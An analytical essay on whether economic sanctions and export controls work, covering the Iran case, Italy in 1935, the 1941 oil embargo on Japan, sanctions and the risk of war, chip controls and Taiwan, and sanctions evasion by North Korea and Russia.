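On Hufbauer's scale, a coder who took the second aim and stopped in 2016 might give 3 for the result and 3 for the contribution, which multiply to 9, just enough for a success. A coder who used the senders' original demand might give 2 and 3, which multiply to 6, a failure. CNAS treated the Obama-era sanctions as a success in 2019, after the United States had left the agreement. In TIES, the natural label for 2015 is a negotiated settlement, which only some researchers count as a success. To apply Pape's test, a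 coder would have to judge whether Iran gave way to the sanctions or to the fear of an Israeli or American air strike, and both pressures had been present for years.

Analysts also have to choose how many cases to count. Iran counts as one success and one failure if 2010–2015 and 2018 onwards are treated as separate cases because the American demands changed, but as a single failure if they are treated as one case. Hufbauer and colleagues split some long disputes in this way, marking the threats against North Korea in 1993–1994 as a success and the renewed pressure from 2002 as a failure. Their 2007 edition has a single entry for American sanctions on Iran from 1984, with a score of 4.

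It seems most likely that heavy, widely supported sanctions helped to win a limited concession, and that the United States then lost it by withdrawing the relief it had promised. Critics of the agreement reply that the concession was temporary anyway. But later events suggest that coercion depends on the sender's promises as much as on its threats. According to the law firm Steptoe, Tehran no longer trusts Washington to deliver sanctions relief and wants lasting leverage from controlling the strait instead. This is the firm's assessment rather than an Iranian statement, though it is consistent with Drezner's argument about how states behave when they expect conflict to continue.

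### How much carries over to denying a technology

The success rates above do not measure whether export controls keep goods from their targets. Pape excludes what he calls strategic embargoes, which withhold particular critical goods to prevent or delay an adversary's military progress. He does not regard them as coercion because they stay in place whatever the target does. Hufbauer and colleagues generally leave out narrow controls on weapons and their ingredients, and in most cases do not score whether such controls blocked the goods. TIES includes the denial of strategic materials among the issues it records, but still classifies the outcome by who gave way.

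Hufbauer's study includes some cases of denial, but its scores for them can mislead, because a policy that delays a bomb by ten years fails as coercion but may be a considerable success as denial. The study gives a failing score of 6 to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Hufbauer and his colleagues included CoCom because it aimed to weaken whole economies as well as restrict military goods, and they think Soviet mismanagement did far more damage than the embargo. Yet they also say that the loss of critical components and technology held back particular Soviet and Chinese weapons. They score the efforts to stop India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons mostly as failures, but say that denying them key parts such as centrifuges "no doubt added years" to the work. They do not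 estimate how many years.

The study's clearest success of this kind is Iraq after 1991. It credits the sanctions with helping to prevent Saddam Hussein from rebuilding his chemical, biological and nuclear arsenal. That success required an almost complete trade embargo under a UN mandate, backed by air patrols and occasional strikes, against a country that had just lost a war. Chip controls cover one class of goods, and their main target is one of the world's largest manufacturers.

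Some findings about coercion apply differently when the aim is to deny a rival technology. Hufbauer's study found that sanctions worked more often when they cost the target more of its national income, but a chip control could delay a Chinese military programme at little cost to China's economy, or cost China a great deal without causing any delay. An expectation of future conflict makes a rival less likely to concede, but it is also the main reason to deny that rival the technology. If Washington uses access to the same chips to bargain for concessions, the low success rates of sanctions against adversaries become relevant again.

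Help from third countries matters to both aims, but the older studies measured it in a way suited to coercion. Hufbauer and colleagues counted open support and aid for the target and deliberately left out covert trade, which they regarded as part of every case. Whether chip controls succeed depends largely on how much covert trade gets through. Bryan Early's later work on sanctions busting examines third-country trade more directly.

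The scholar David Baldwin argued that sanctions partly succeed if they harm a target that refuses to comply. Pape objected that on this definition sanctions could never fail, so no evidence could count against them. The same objection applies to denial if a defender of chip controls treats any lost shipment as proof that they work. To avoid this problem, officials would have to say in advance how many blocked chips, what rise in price or how many months of delay they expect.

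## Do sanctions make war more likely?

Sanctions can make war more likely, though the evidence comes mainly from one extreme case. Japan attacked the United States and the European colonies in Asia less than five months after losing most of its oil supply in July 1941. But Japan was already fighting in China and had decided to expand southwards before the embargo began. Statistical studies find that sanctions and military clashes tend to occur together, but governments often impose sanctions in disputes that are already dangerous. Whether chip controls make a Chinese attack on Taiwan more or less likely is still debated.

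### Italy and the oil embargo that never came

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. The League's Covenant was stricter than the UN Charter. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of its promises was considered to have committed an act of war against all the other members, which had agreed to cut off trade and finance with it. About fifty members agreed to sanctions, which took effect on 18 November. They stopped lending Italy money, buying its goods, and selling it arms, rubber, tin and several other metals.

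The League of Nations' sanctions against Italy left out oil, although Italy produced almost none and its lorries, aircraft and warships could not move without it. One reason was that the United States, the world's largest producer, did not belong to the League. President Franklin Roosevelt asked American companies to limit their shipments to Italy, but the shipments rose.

In early November a League committee agreed in principle to add oil to the list. Benito Mussolini, Italy's dictator, then warned the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, that an oil embargo would mean war. British ministers feared that he might attack their Mediterranean fleet in desperation. They expected to win such a war but to lose ships they might need against Germany or Japan. The committee postponed its decision, and in December Laval and the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, drew up a plan to give Italy much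 of Ethiopia. The plan leaked to the press, and the outcry forced Hoare to resign. In February 1936 League experts estimated that an oil embargo would work only if the United States also limited its sales, and that it would take at least three months. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital on 5 May, and the League ended its sanctions in July.

Mussolini's threat of war had worked, but nobody found out whether he meant it, because the League never imposed an oil embargo. He had reason to avoid war with Britain, because it could have closed the Suez Canal and stranded his army in Africa. According to the memoirs of Paul Schmidt, Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini said in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. He may have been exaggerating to make the League look foolish, since its experts had thought it would take months. The case shows that a threat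 of war can deter governments from imposing sanctions, but it is little evidence of whether an embargo would have led to war.

The milder sanctions did have political effects. Mussolini used them to rally Italians, and many women gave up their wedding rings to add to the state's gold reserves. In April 1935 Italy had joined Britain and France in opposing German expansion, but in October 1936 it signed a cooperation protocol with Germany. The historian Nicholas Mulder, in *The Economic Weapon* (2022), argues that fear of blockade pushed Italy, Germany and Japan to seek self-sufficiency, partly by conquering territory that had the materials they lacked. If he is right, sanctions can raise the risk of war even in states that have only seen others sanctioned. But Italy invaded Ethiopia before the League imposed any sanctions, and the civil war in Spain also drew Rome and Berlin together.

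### How Japan lost its oil

Japan depended for oil on a country that opposed its war in China. Jeffrey Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, puts imports at 90 per cent of its oil, with three-quarters or more of them coming from the United States. The only other convenient source was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Washington restricted its exports in stages:

- **January 1940:** The United States ended its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan, after six months' notice.
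- **July 1940:** Roosevelt restricted aviation fuel of 87 octane or more and some grades of steel and scrap iron.
- **September 1940:** He banned exports of all scrap iron to Japan.
- **December 1940 and January 1941:** The restrictions grew to cover iron ore, steel, copper, zinc and nickel.

The fuel ban had a large gap, because Japan could still buy petrol just below the octane limit. According to the Korean historian An Jae-ik's *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (2024), a study of how the asset freeze became an embargo, US officials found that Japanese buyers were importing aviation fuel mixed into ordinary petrol and separating it at home. The gradual approach gave Japan time to stockpile. In the eleven weeks to 31 May 1941, American companies shipped about 4.65 million barrels of oil to Japan, more than in the previous eight months.

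Roosevelt held off on cutting Japan's oil supply because he feared what Japan would do without it. On 24 July 1941 he told the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, that a cut-off would have given Japan "an incentive or a pretext" to seize the Dutch East Indies, according to the 1941 *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)*. American analysts had reached a similar view that spring. According to An, two government reports concluded that Japan had enough oil for about two years of war and would have no choice but to occupy the Indies if its imports stopped.

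By then Japanese troops were moving into southern French Indochina, within reach of Malaya, Singapore and the Indies. At the same meeting Roosevelt offered to seek an international guarantee of Indochina's neutrality if Japan withdrew. Two days later he froze Japanese assets in the United States, and Britain and the Netherlands took similar steps. Record reports that together these measures destroyed between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade.

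Japan had about 54 million barrels of oil in stock and reserved 29 million of them for the navy, according to the naval affairs site CIMSEC. It had imported about 37 million barrels in 1940. Japanese leaders disagreed about how long the stocks would last. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's Planning Board, warned in September that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, even with strict limits on civilian use. Either way, every month of talks left Japan with less oil for a war.

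### Whether Roosevelt intended a full embargo

After the freeze, a Japanese buyer of American oil needed both an export licence and the release of frozen dollars to pay for it. Roosevelt seems to have wanted some oil to keep flowing. He described the freeze as a noose around Japan's neck that he could tighten now and then. On 31 July he approved a policy letter, *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*, that would have capped most petroleum exports at their 1935–36 level and banned only those of higher quality.

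In practice the oil stopped completely. A committee led by Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, controlled the frozen dollars and did not release them. On 7 August the Treasury Department (1941) sent the State Department a procedure that allowed payment for petroleum where an export licence existed. But by the middle of the month, An writes, officials had licensed only about $180,000 of the $2.1 million of oil Japan had applied to buy, and Acheson's committee was blocking payment even for that.

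Historians have long blamed Roosevelt's subordinates for the oil embargo on Japan. By An's account, Irvine Anderson attributed it to bureaucratic confusion, while Jonathan Utley thought Acheson had imposed it on his own authority. An disagrees with both. The letter Roosevelt approved stated that the committee was holding applications "without action". An official had proposed stopping all trade for two weeks to see how Japan reacted. Japan responded by asking for a summit, which suggested the pressure was working. When Nomura complained about the embargo on 28 August, Roosevelt replied that oil could still go to Japan within the quota, but did nothing to release it.

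The documents are strong evidence that Roosevelt knew about the embargo and weaker evidence that he had planned it. The record suggests that he may have feared looking weak if he reversed it, or may have decided that war was coming anyway. Lehmann (2009) goes further than An, concluding that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy that began soon after the First World War.

Scholars also disagree about whether Roosevelt wanted the war itself (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues 2013, *Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War*). Marc Trachtenberg argues that Roosevelt used the crisis with Japan as a way into the war against Germany. Dan Reiter replies that the oil restrictions were meant to deter Japan. If Trachtenberg is right, 1941 is a poor example of sanctions leading to war by miscalculation, because Roosevelt expected them to lead to war. Roosevelt's earlier caution over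 oil and his military chiefs' wish to avoid a second front fit Reiter's view better, at least until August.

### Did the embargo cause the Pacific War?

Scott Sagan, in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), argues that Japan's leaders were not irrational. They knew that they would probably lose a long war but thought that the alternative, giving up their empire under economic pressure, was worse. Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), offers a more general explanation. A state that depends on trade has good reason to keep the peace while it expects the trade to continue, but the same dependence becomes a reason to fight when it expects to be cut off. In simplified form, the value of continued peace is:

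V = p × B − (1 − p) × C

Suppose a state gains 10 if trade continues and loses 30 if it is cut off. If the chance that trade continues is 0.9, the expected value of peaceful trade is 9 − 3 = 6. If that chance falls to 0.5, the expected value is 5 − 15 = −10, and a risky war may look better. The theory fits Japan's deliberations after the freeze, when ministers repeatedly discussed how fast oil was running out.

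The opposing view rests on decisions Japan made before the freeze. In *Japan's Decision for War*, part of the US Army's history of the period, Morton dates the policy of expansion into Southeast Asia to 1936. By January 1941 Japanese pilots were photographing the Malayan coast, and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had ordered a study of an attack on Pearl Harbor. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, a conference before the emperor approved the advance into Indochina and Thailand and declared that "the possibility of becoming involved in a war" with Britain and America would not deter Japan.

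Japan had planned for war and even said it was willing to fight, but it had not yet decided to attack when the freeze came. Its position then hardened in steps. Morton finds that the army and navy agreed on a strategy against the Western powers only in August. On 6 September an imperial conference decided to continue negotiating but to prepare for war if there was no reasonable hope of success by early October. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, resigned in October after failing to persuade his war minister, Hideki Tojo, to withdraw troops from China, and Tojo replaced him. A conference on 5 November set a deadline for the talks, later extended to 29 November, and the final decision for war came on 1 December.

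During these months Japan still wanted a deal that included oil. In its last proposal it offered to leave southern Indochina at once in return for oil, resumed trade and an American promise not to interfere in its settlement with China. Even after the final order to attack, Japanese commanders had instructions to call off the operation if the talks succeeded. Washington considered a temporary compromise, but China protested and Churchill backed China. On 26 November the US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, instead repeated the demand that Japan leave both China and Indochina.

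The embargo probably explains the timing of Japan's attack better than it explains the conflict. Without the embargo, Japan might have waited, and by 1942 Germany's difficulties in Russia could have made war with America look less attractive. But the two governments failed to agree mainly because of China, where Japan had been at war since 1937. Record accepts both points, calling Japanese aggression the root cause and the embargo a provocation. He also thinks Japanese leaders feared that withdrawing from China would lead to demands for Manchuria and Korea, much as Drezner's argument about rivals would predict. A smaller demand might have let the United States use the embargo as leverage without forcing Japan to choose between keeping its empire and getting oil.

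American officials had foreseen the danger but misjudged its timing. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* explained that the State Department had avoided an oil embargo partly because it might lead Japan to attack British or Dutch territory. Bacon nevertheless thought that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made a prompt attack on the Indies less likely, since Japan now risked having enemies on all sides. Japan did not attack promptly, but spent the next four months preparing.

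### Statistics on sanctions and armed conflict

In *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* (2007), Lektzian and Sprecher compared many pairs of countries over time to test whether sanctions replace military force or lead to it. They found a statistically significant increase in the probability of force after a sanction. This means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase, though a statistically significant effect can still be small.

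Lektzian and Sprecher argue that sanctions work as signals. A government that accepts a real cost to impose one shows that it cares about the issue, so the target may give way before anyone fights. A sanction that costs the government little shows much less. They say democratic leaders are in a particularly awkward position because they lose political support at home if they back down, but also face pressure to choose sanctions that cost their own voters nothing. The target doubts their resolve, and they then have to escalate or back down in public. The study finds that democracies are highly likely to enter a military dispute after using sanctions.

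Researchers studying whether sanctions make war more likely usually count militarised interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. A naval show of force can count as a dispute, so an increase in disputes does not necessarily mean an equal increase in wars.

A larger problem is that governments do not choose whom to sanction at random. Imagine 1,000 pairs of countries, of which 100 are hostile and 900 are on good terms. Each hostile pair has a 20 per cent chance of a military dispute in a given year, each friendly pair has a 1 per cent chance, and sanctions have no effect at all. If governments impose sanctions in 50 of the hostile pairs and none of the friendly ones, the expected result is:

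- **With sanctions:** 10 disputes in 50 pairs, or 20 per cent.
- **Without sanctions:** 10 + 9 = 19 disputes in 950 pairs, or 2 per cent.

Disputes are ten times as common among the sanctioned pairs of states, although sanctions caused none of them. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing pairs with similar military strength and histories of conflict. But they cannot easily measure what leaders knew at the time, such as an intelligence report that the target was preparing to attack. The bias can also make sanctions look less dangerous than they are, since a government may choose sanctions because it has decided not to fight.

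*Sanctioning violence*, a later study of pairs of states from 1914 to 2000, finds that countries under sanctions are also more likely to face military action from states that did not impose them. Its explanation is that sanctions mark the target as an acceptable victim. An equally plausible explanation is that aggressive or unstable states attract both sanctions and attacks. Sanctions might also prevent later conflicts by deterring their target or similar countries. Petrescu (2007), in *Rethinking Economic Sanction Success*, examines this possibility using data on sanctions and military disputes.

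These findings have limited relevance to Taiwan. *Sanctioning violence* is about force used against the sanctioned state, and it describes the earlier research as showing that governments are more likely to attack the countries they sanction. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States, which had sanctioned it, and the fear today is that China, under sanctions, would attack Taiwan, a third party. An average across all military disputes is weak evidence of how often sanctioned states do that.

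### Chip controls and an attack on Taiwan

Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips, and it has never renounced force. The "silicon shield" theory is that China would not attack because a war would cut off chips it needs. The Council on Foreign Relations put China's self-sufficiency in chips at about 16 per cent, against an official target of 40 per cent by 2020. Estimates of how much Taiwan supplies vary. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* attributes 70 per cent of China's shortfall to TSMC alone, whereas Asia Times gives Taiwan about a third of China's total supply. These estimates conflict if they measure the same thing, but under either one China could lose a large share of its chips in a war.

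One objection to chip controls is that they weaken the deterrent created by China's dependence on Taiwanese chips. If Washington already stops China from buying TSMC's best chips, Beijing would lose less in a war that destroyed the factories. An article in Lawfare and the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* both raise this possibility. The reasoning is sound, but it applies mainly to the most advanced chips. China still buys many others from Taiwan, and a war would also threaten its shipping, foreign markets and access to dollars. Beijing also has a policy of replacing foreign chips, so its dependence would probably fall even without the controls, though more slowly.

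Controls on chipmaking machines could make war less likely. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger asks whether the United States and its allies should restrict machines and design software more widely, including those for older chips. China would then have to import chips for longer and have more to lose from a war. He acknowledges that this could be costly for the United States. It would also deter an attack only if China could still buy the chips, so a government that wanted to strengthen this deterrent would restrict the machines but sell the processors. American policy has moved slightly in that direction since the United States approved H200 sales in December 2025, though for commercial and diplomatic reasons.

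A second objection is that Beijing might invade Taiwan to secure advanced chips for itself or to deny them to the United States, a theory described in Asia Times. In the newspaper column *US-China tech war*, Dodwell (2023) also argues that American efforts to contain China's technology put Taiwan at risk. But a captured factory would probably lose its foreign supplies, and it would need engineers willing to work for the invader. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) recalls his 2021 proposal that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machines if China invaded. That would remove the incentive to invade for the chips, but it would not deter an attack meant to deny them to the United States, since destroying the machines would achieve the attacker's aim.

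Japan went to war in 1941 after the United States embargoed its oil, and chip controls could create a similar incentive for China. If Chinese leaders believed that the controls would leave them steadily weaker, they might prefer to fight early. In other respects the cases differ a great deal. Chips already in use keep working for years, whereas a navy stops when its oil runs out. Japan could hope to pump oil from captured wells, but a captured chip factory would soon need foreign help. Japan also lost most of its foreign trade within weeks, while the chip controls cover a small part of China's.

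Supporters argue that the controls make an attack on Taiwan less likely by delaying China's military modernisation. Advanced chips could help China design weapons, analyse intelligence and direct large numbers of drones. But an invasion would also need landing ships, missiles and trained troops, and most military equipment uses older chips that China can make or buy. Any delay would therefore probably affect only part of what China needs for an attack, and nobody has published a convincing estimate of its length.

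The controls may barely affect Beijing's decision about whether to invade Taiwan. China's claim to the island concerns sovereignty and the Communist Party's standing at home, and its leaders would have to weigh the chance of American intervention and of a failed landing before they considered chips. China has not invaded in the four years since the first controls, but an attack in any given year was unlikely anyway, so this is weak evidence for any side. Historians can use Japan's wartime records to follow what its ministers said about oil almost meeting by meeting, but there is no comparable public record of how China's leaders discuss chips and Taiwan.

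## Did sanctions keep goods from North Korea and Russia?

Sanctions cut the flow of goods to North Korea and Russia but did not stop it. North Korea lost most of its legal exports after 2017, yet it then tested missiles about twice as often as before. Russia lost nearly all its direct supplies of Western electronics in 2022, then bought many of the same parts through China and Hong Kong, often at higher prices. Most of these goods are cheap and common, which makes them harder to police than AI servers.

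### The UN measures against North Korea

The UN Security Council adopted ten sanctions resolutions against North Korea between 2006 and 2017, in response to six nuclear tests and repeated missile launches. The early resolutions focused on weapons, while those of 2016 and 2017 also targeted export income and fuel. In August 2017 the Council banned all North Korean exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood. Steptoe describes coal as the country's largest source of external revenue.

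The limits on oil tightened within months. In September the Council capped sales of refined products, such as petrol and diesel, at 2 million barrels a year from January 2018, according to the United Nations' *8042nd Meeting (Night)*. North Korea tested a long-range missile in November, and in December the Council lowered the cap to 500,000 barrels. The UN Security Council's December resolution, *S/RES/2397 (2017)*, applies the cap to all suppliers combined and covers deliveries by a member's ships or nationals, wherever the fuel comes from. According to a United Nations summary, crude oil has a looser limit of 4 million barrels a year. That was roughly what analysts thought China was already supplying. The December resolution also gave countries two years to send home the North Koreans working there.

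China accounts for about nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade, so the bans depended mainly on Chinese customs officers. Chinese customs figures put imports from North Korea at about $1.7 billion in 2017 and $0.2 billion in 2018, a fall of almost 90 per cent. China's exports to North Korea fell by about a third. These figures leave out smuggled coal and most of the crude oil that China sends by pipeline. Total trade between the two countries fell even more steeply in 2020, by about four-fifths, when North Korea closed its own border against Covid-19. By 2024 it had recovered to more than $2 billion, less than half its 2016 level.

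### Monitoring after Russia's veto

Until 2024 a UN Panel of Experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea and published its findings. Russia had voted for all ten sanctions resolutions, but in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the Panel, whose mandate expired on 30 April, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Panel had begun investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia, which break the UN embargo. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other states founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the Panel's work.

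The team isn't a UN body, and neither China nor Russia takes part. It relies heavily on intelligence from its own members, so outsiders cannot check many of its claims. Some of its evidence is easier to check, including satellite images of ships in port and missile wreckage that independent investigators examined in Ukraine.

The oil cap seems to have failed from the start. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), notes that the Panel found breaches every year from 2018. For 2024, governments reported deliveries of about 300,000 barrels, some 60 per cent of the cap. But the Open Source Centre, a British research group, and the BBC counted 43 visits by North Korean tankers to one terminal in Russia's Far East between March and October. They estimated that the tankers carried away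 more than a million barrels, over twice the annual cap.

The rule on workers has failed in much the same way. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), published in September, estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work in at least 17 countries. They earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most are in China, but 15,000 to 30,000 are in Russia, where some enter on student visas and some build military drones. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) puts the total at around 100,000, the top of that very wide range. In early 2024, the UN Panel counted more than 100,000 workers in about 40 countries. The drop to 17 countries may mean that some governments complied, or only that the two bodies counted differently.

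North Korea also has income that a trade ban cannot stop. Its hackers stole at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion from a single exchange, according to the team's findings in Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) reports that the State Department later put the full-year total above $2 billion. Even the high estimate for workers' earnings is less than half of that, though thieves lose part of what they steal when they launder it.

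North Korea earned more from arms sales to Russia. One member of the monitoring team estimates that Russian ships carried as many as 9 million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea in 2024. The Open Source Centre estimates 4.2 million to 5.8 million for a longer period, August 2023 to March 2025, so the first estimate may be too high. According to the team, North Korea also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles and received air-defence and electronic warfare equipment. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, found recently made foreign components in the wreckage of these missiles, so North Korea's missile factories were evidently still obtaining parts from abroad.

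The sanctions were meant to stop North Korea's weapons programme, but they did not. North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles between 2006 and 2017, about ten a year. From 2019 to April 2025 it fired about 150, or roughly 24 a year. It declared a moratorium on intercontinental missile tests in 2018, resumed them in 2022 and in 2023 launched a solid-fuel model, which crews can prepare for launch more quickly. As of spring 2025, it had not tested a nuclear device since 2017.

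The number of launches is a rough measure of North Korea's progress, since many of the later missiles were short-range. The programme might also have grown faster without sanctions. But the toughest sanctions came only after North Korea had tested an intercontinental missile, when there was much less left to deny it. Those sanctions did hold down its legal trade for several years, mostly while China chose to enforce them and before Russia needed North Korean shells.

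### The shared list of battlefield goods

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States announced controls on sales of chips, computers, telecoms equipment and other technology to Russia. It also applied a version of the foreign direct product rule to Russia, which extended the controls to many chips made abroad with American tools. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several others adopted their own controls, but China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates did not.

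The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan later agreed on a Common High Priority list, which now has 50 customs categories in six tiers. The top tier consists of integrated circuits for precision-guided weapons. Lower tiers include radio and navigation parts, bearings, optics and computer-controlled machine tools. The categories are broad, so processors shipped under one code could be going to a missile plant or a washing-machine factory.

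The most detailed study of what reached Russia is the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) paper *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, by Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024). They used records of individual Russian import transactions to track the 45 categories of goods then on the list, and a wider set of 485 more detailed categories that they considered critical for Russia's military industry.

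| Period | Listed battlefield goods, monthly average | Wider set of critical components, monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion | $3.21 billion |
| March to July 2022 | $0.57 billion | $1.69 billion |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion | $2.41 billion |
| January to October 2023 | $0.93 billion | $2.29 billion |

Russia's imports of battlefield goods nearly halved and then recovered within six months. Imports in 2023 were 10 per cent below the pre-war average, but that average includes the last quarter of 2021, when Russia was stockpiling for the invasion and imported $1.59 billion a month. Without that quarter, the pre-war average is about $0.89 billion a month, slightly less than Russia imported in 2023. The study also gives a ten-month total of $8.77 billion for 2023, or $0.88 billion a month, which is slightly inconsistent with its other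 figure. On either figure, imports of these goods had returned to roughly their normal value.

Two later papers from the same institute report a much larger and longer fall. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) finds that imports of the listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period. Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data, and the unofficial transaction records are incomplete after 2023, so the paper adds up the sales to Russia that other countries report. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 per cent of the goods in 2023, reports nothing at this level of detail, and Kazakhstan's data stop in February 2024. The paper also compares these reports with the transaction records and finds that China and Hong Kong in particular seemed to report too little.

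The transaction records are the more reliable source for 2023. No source is as good for later years, and the true fall in imports is probably less than half. Russia's military factories were also expanding quickly, so they could have run short of parts even if imports had stayed level.

*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) used the trademarks in Russian import records to identify Western products whatever route they took. It found that Western-branded goods fell from about 50 to 35 per cent of Russia's imports. Among industrial and dual-use goods, brands from neutral countries made up for 23 to 39 per cent of the fall in Western trade, and middlemen selling Western brands made up for another 20 per cent. Between two-fifths and three-fifths of this lost trade therefore had no replacement. These figures cover far more than weapons parts, which the Russian state presumably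 works harder to obtain.

### Through China, Hong Kong and Central Asia

A chip can be designed by an American company, made in Malaysia, sold by a company in Hong Kong and last shipped from a port in mainland China. Bilousova and colleagues traced each of these stages for battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023. In the table, "the coalition" means the countries that had imposed controls.

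| Stage | Coalition | Mainland China | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the maker | 43.9% | 41.0% | Not given |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | 63.1% | Not given |
| Final seller to Russia | 9.7% | 38.0% | 30.9% |
| Last place of shipment | 4.8% | 53.2% | 22.7% |

Turkish firms made 6.9 per cent of the final sales and firms in the United Arab Emirates made 3.3 per cent. Western companies had designed or branded almost half the goods, but less than 5 per cent of the goods by value were shipped from countries where those companies' own governments could stop them at the border.

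China's share has since risen from 25–30 per cent before the war to about 75–85 per cent, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026). Chinese factories have almost completely replaced Western ones for some products, such as power converters. For processors and some other integrated circuits, most replacements came through Hong Kong, which suggests that Russia was still getting Western-made chips from traders there. But it was getting fewer of them. Risinger and colleagues report that Hong Kong's monthly sales of top-tier chips barely replaced what the Netherlands alone had supplied before the invasion.

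Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that EU exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by 30 per cent relative to other goods. This replaced only a small fraction of the EU's lost direct sales to Russia, though the share could be large for particular products. Some exporters declared shipments for Kazakhstan and sent them by road through Russia, but the goods disappeared on the way. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* that such losses made up around half of the EU's abnormal exports to Central Asia. An exporting country could stop much of this by refusing to let sanctioned goods cross Russia.

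### What Russia paid

The controls also raised Russia's costs. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, compared the prices of Chinese exports to Russia and to other countries. Between 2021 and 2024, prices of export-controlled goods rose by an average of 87 per cent for Russia and 9 per cent for other buyers, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Russia's prices therefore rose by about 72 per cent relative to those of other buyers (1.87 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 1.72). The same study found that prices of sanctioned goods from Turkey rose by 25 to 55 per cent, according to Fortune (2025).

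The KSE researchers measure the level of the markup rather than its growth:

premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price other buyers pay) − 1

Risinger and Hilgenstock find that Russia paid about 300 per cent more than other customers for listed goods from China in 2025, the equivalent of paying $40 for a part that others buy for $10. But Russia's premium over world prices, across all its suppliers, was below 50 per cent for most of the war. The results depend heavily on how the researchers treat outliers and combine items as different as bearings and radar parts. Russia was already paying China more than others did in 2021, perhaps because it ordered better versions or smaller batches, so the growth in the premium since then is better evidence that sanctions had an effect than the 300 per cent figure.

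When prices rise, the value of imports understates the fall in quantity. If the value falls by 10 per cent while prices rise by 40 per cent, the quantity falls by about 36 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.64). Russia may therefore still have been short of parts in 2023, when its imports appeared to recover, although nobody has measured the loss reliably. Most of the extra money seems to go to the sellers. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (2025), from the French economic research centre CEPII, attributes the general rise in Russia's import prices mainly to exporters' larger margins rather than the expense of roundabout routes. Even at double the price, a chip worth a few dollars is a small part of the cost of a missile.

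### The threat to foreign banks

On 22 December 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which allowed the US Treasury to impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. The Treasury could freeze a bank's assets in the United States or restrict its correspondent accounts, the accounts at American banks that it uses to make dollar payments. A bank could lose access to dollar payments even if the Russian transaction was in yuan or roubles.

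A bank has much more to lose in such a case than a small trading company does. Suppose a bank earns $5 million a year from Russian trade and $500 million from business that needs dollars. If it faces even a 2 per cent chance of losing the dollar business, the expected loss is $10 million, and it should drop its Russian customers.

In early 2024 many Chinese and Turkish banks began to delay or refuse payments from Russia, including some for harmless goods. In June the US Treasury widened its threat to sanction foreign banks, so that it covered dealings with almost any Russian firm or bank under its main sanctions programme. Russian importers turned to small regional banks with little dollar business and to agents who took a commission for arranging payment.

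The sharpest change in shipments came in India. Its sales to Russia of one group of listed electronics averaged at most about $10 million a month in 2023, but reached $137 million in August 2024. A senior Treasury official had reportedly sent a warning letter to India's banking association in July, and in September the sales fell to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues take the drop as a sign of the threat's power, though they think Indian and Russian trade politics also played a part. Malaysia's sales of bearings, optics and similar parts peaked at $20 million that August and were below $1 million a month for most of 2025.

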